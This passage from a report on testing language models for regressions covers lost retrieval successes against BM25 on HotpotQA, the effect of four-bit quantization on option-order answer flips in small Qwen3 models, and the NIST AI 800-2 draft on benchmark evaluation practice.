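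A second control tested whether the lost searches led to wrong answers. For each new program, they took every HotpotQA question on which it had lost BM25's success and an equal number of random questions on which both programs had succeeded. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then answered each question from BM25's passages and from the new program's. The table shows how often a right answer became wrong:

| New program | Search success lost | Both searches succeeded |
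|---|---|---|
| BGE | 24 of 143 (17%) | 9 of 143 (6%) |
| E5 | 33 of 156 (21%) | 2 of 156 (1%) |
| SPLADE | 19 of 125 (15%) | 9 of 125 (7%) |

Without the control, the 17% for BGE would overstate the harm from failed searches, because some answers went wrong even when both searches succeeded. The difference is clear for BGE and E5 but only just significant for SPLADE. The control questions match the others only in number, so they may differ in difficulty.

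The model used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the errors in the control group. In BGE's control group, the model had answered 29 questions correctly from BM25's passages, but it got nine of them wrong with the new passages. Changes in the order of the passages or in which irrelevant passages were included may have contributed. But many HotpotQA questions require information from two passages, and a search counted as successful if it found at least one, so some of the new searches may have missed the second. When Irankhah and Arif required searches to find every relevant passage, the share of BM25's successes that the new programs lost rose from about 2% to between 12% and 17%.

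They also used McNemar's test to compare BGE with E5 on the questions where BM25 had succeeded. On Natural Questions with ten results, BGE alone lost 60 questions and E5 alone lost 26 ($p = 0.0003$). E5 may have done better because its developers had trained it on Natural Questions. On FiQA, E5 lost more than BGE. With five results, the p-value was 0.035, but Holm's correction for the five list lengths raised it to 0.11.

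### The same model with less precise numbers

*Bits or permutations?* (November 2026) comes closer to a regression test for option order, because the two versions of each model differ only in how precisely they store its parameters. Three Intel researchers simulated this compression on two small Qwen3 models. They gave each version 1,200 four-option questions in eight orders, made up of the four rotations of the original order and the four of its reverse:

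| | 0.6 billion, 16 bits | 0.6 billion, 4 bits | 1.7 billion, 16 bits | 1.7 billion, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.4% | 35.1% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| Pairs of orders with different answers | 42% | 64% | 28% | 34% |
| Questions with any flip over eight orders | 77% | 93% | 55% | 64% |
| Most frequent letter | D (40%) | A (78%) | A (29%) | B (37%) |

Both models flipped their answers more often at four bits than at 16, and each favored a different letter than it had at 16 bits. A correction for letter preference estimated on the 16-bit version would therefore be wrong for the four-bit version.

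The researchers then asked whether the lower accuracy alone could explain the extra flips. They imagined replacing a share $r$ of the 16-bit model's answers with random guesses, choosing $r$ to match the compressed model's accuracy. If $F_0$ is the original share of pairs with different answers, the expected share is

$$(1 - r)^2 F_0 + 0.75\,\bigl(1 - (1 - r)^2\bigr)$$

The first term covers pairs in which neither answer is replaced. The second covers all other pairs, whose answers differ 75% of the time because at least one is a random guess among four options. For the larger model, $r$ is 0.13 and $F_0$ is 0.277, so the formula gives about 39%. The compressed model's actual figure was 34%.

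That is fewer flips than random errors would produce, but it doesn't show that compression left order sensitivity unchanged. A model that gets a question wrong often chooses the same wrong option in several orders, so real errors tend to cause fewer flips than random ones. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the comparison a weak test. Random guessing doesn't explain the change in letter preference, because it would have spread the answers more evenly across the letters, and they became less even.

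Rounding itself may not have caused that preference. When the team instead added random noise of the same size to the smaller model's parameters, the unevenness stayed near its original level in one attempt and more than doubled in another. Two equally large disturbances can therefore have quite different effects, so test results for one compressed copy may not apply to another.

Compression to four bits also changed which questions tended to flip. The Spearman correlation between how often each question flipped at 16 bits and at four bits was only 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.64 for the larger one. A team that retests only the questions on which the old version flipped could therefore miss most of the new problems. This shortcut would be much safer at eight bits, where the correlations with the 16-bit results were 0.95 and 0.97.

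The eight-bit versions also show why a margin is useful. Their accuracy fell by 0.7 and 0.4 points, and both confidence intervals exclude zero, so they would fail a test for any decline but pass one with a two-point margin. These models are very small and use the simplest kind of compression, and better methods usually do less damage at four bits.

### What the NIST draft asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models on benchmarks. According to the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, use or test AI systems. NIST invited comments until the end of March.

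Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft practice by practice. Several of the practices it cites would help with a regression test:

- making results comparable between models
- choosing how many times to run each item
- tracking results over time
- testing how sensitive the results are to the prompt
- considering the publication of results for individual items

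The draft also cautions that a statistical analysis may leave out variation caused by prompt format. The practices cited in the comment deal with format in general, so an evaluator could follow them without reordering the options.

The Princeton researchers recommend that NIST make repeated runs a basic requirement. They say its draft treats them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In their own study, they ran each task five times and tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while their combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. That measure covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and includes much more than the effects of order, so the result doesn't contradict the strong link between accuracy and flip rate that Ok and colleagues found. It does support testing stability separately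 after each update.

Publishing results for individual items would matter most to people outside the company. Suppose a developer reports only that the number of flips on 500 items rose from 60 to 75. If all 60 of the old flips are among the 75 new ones, McNemar's test compares 0 with 15, and $p$ is below 0.001. If none of them are, it compares 60 with 75, and $p$ is about 0.2. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell whether the rise is strong evidence of a regression or could easily be chance.
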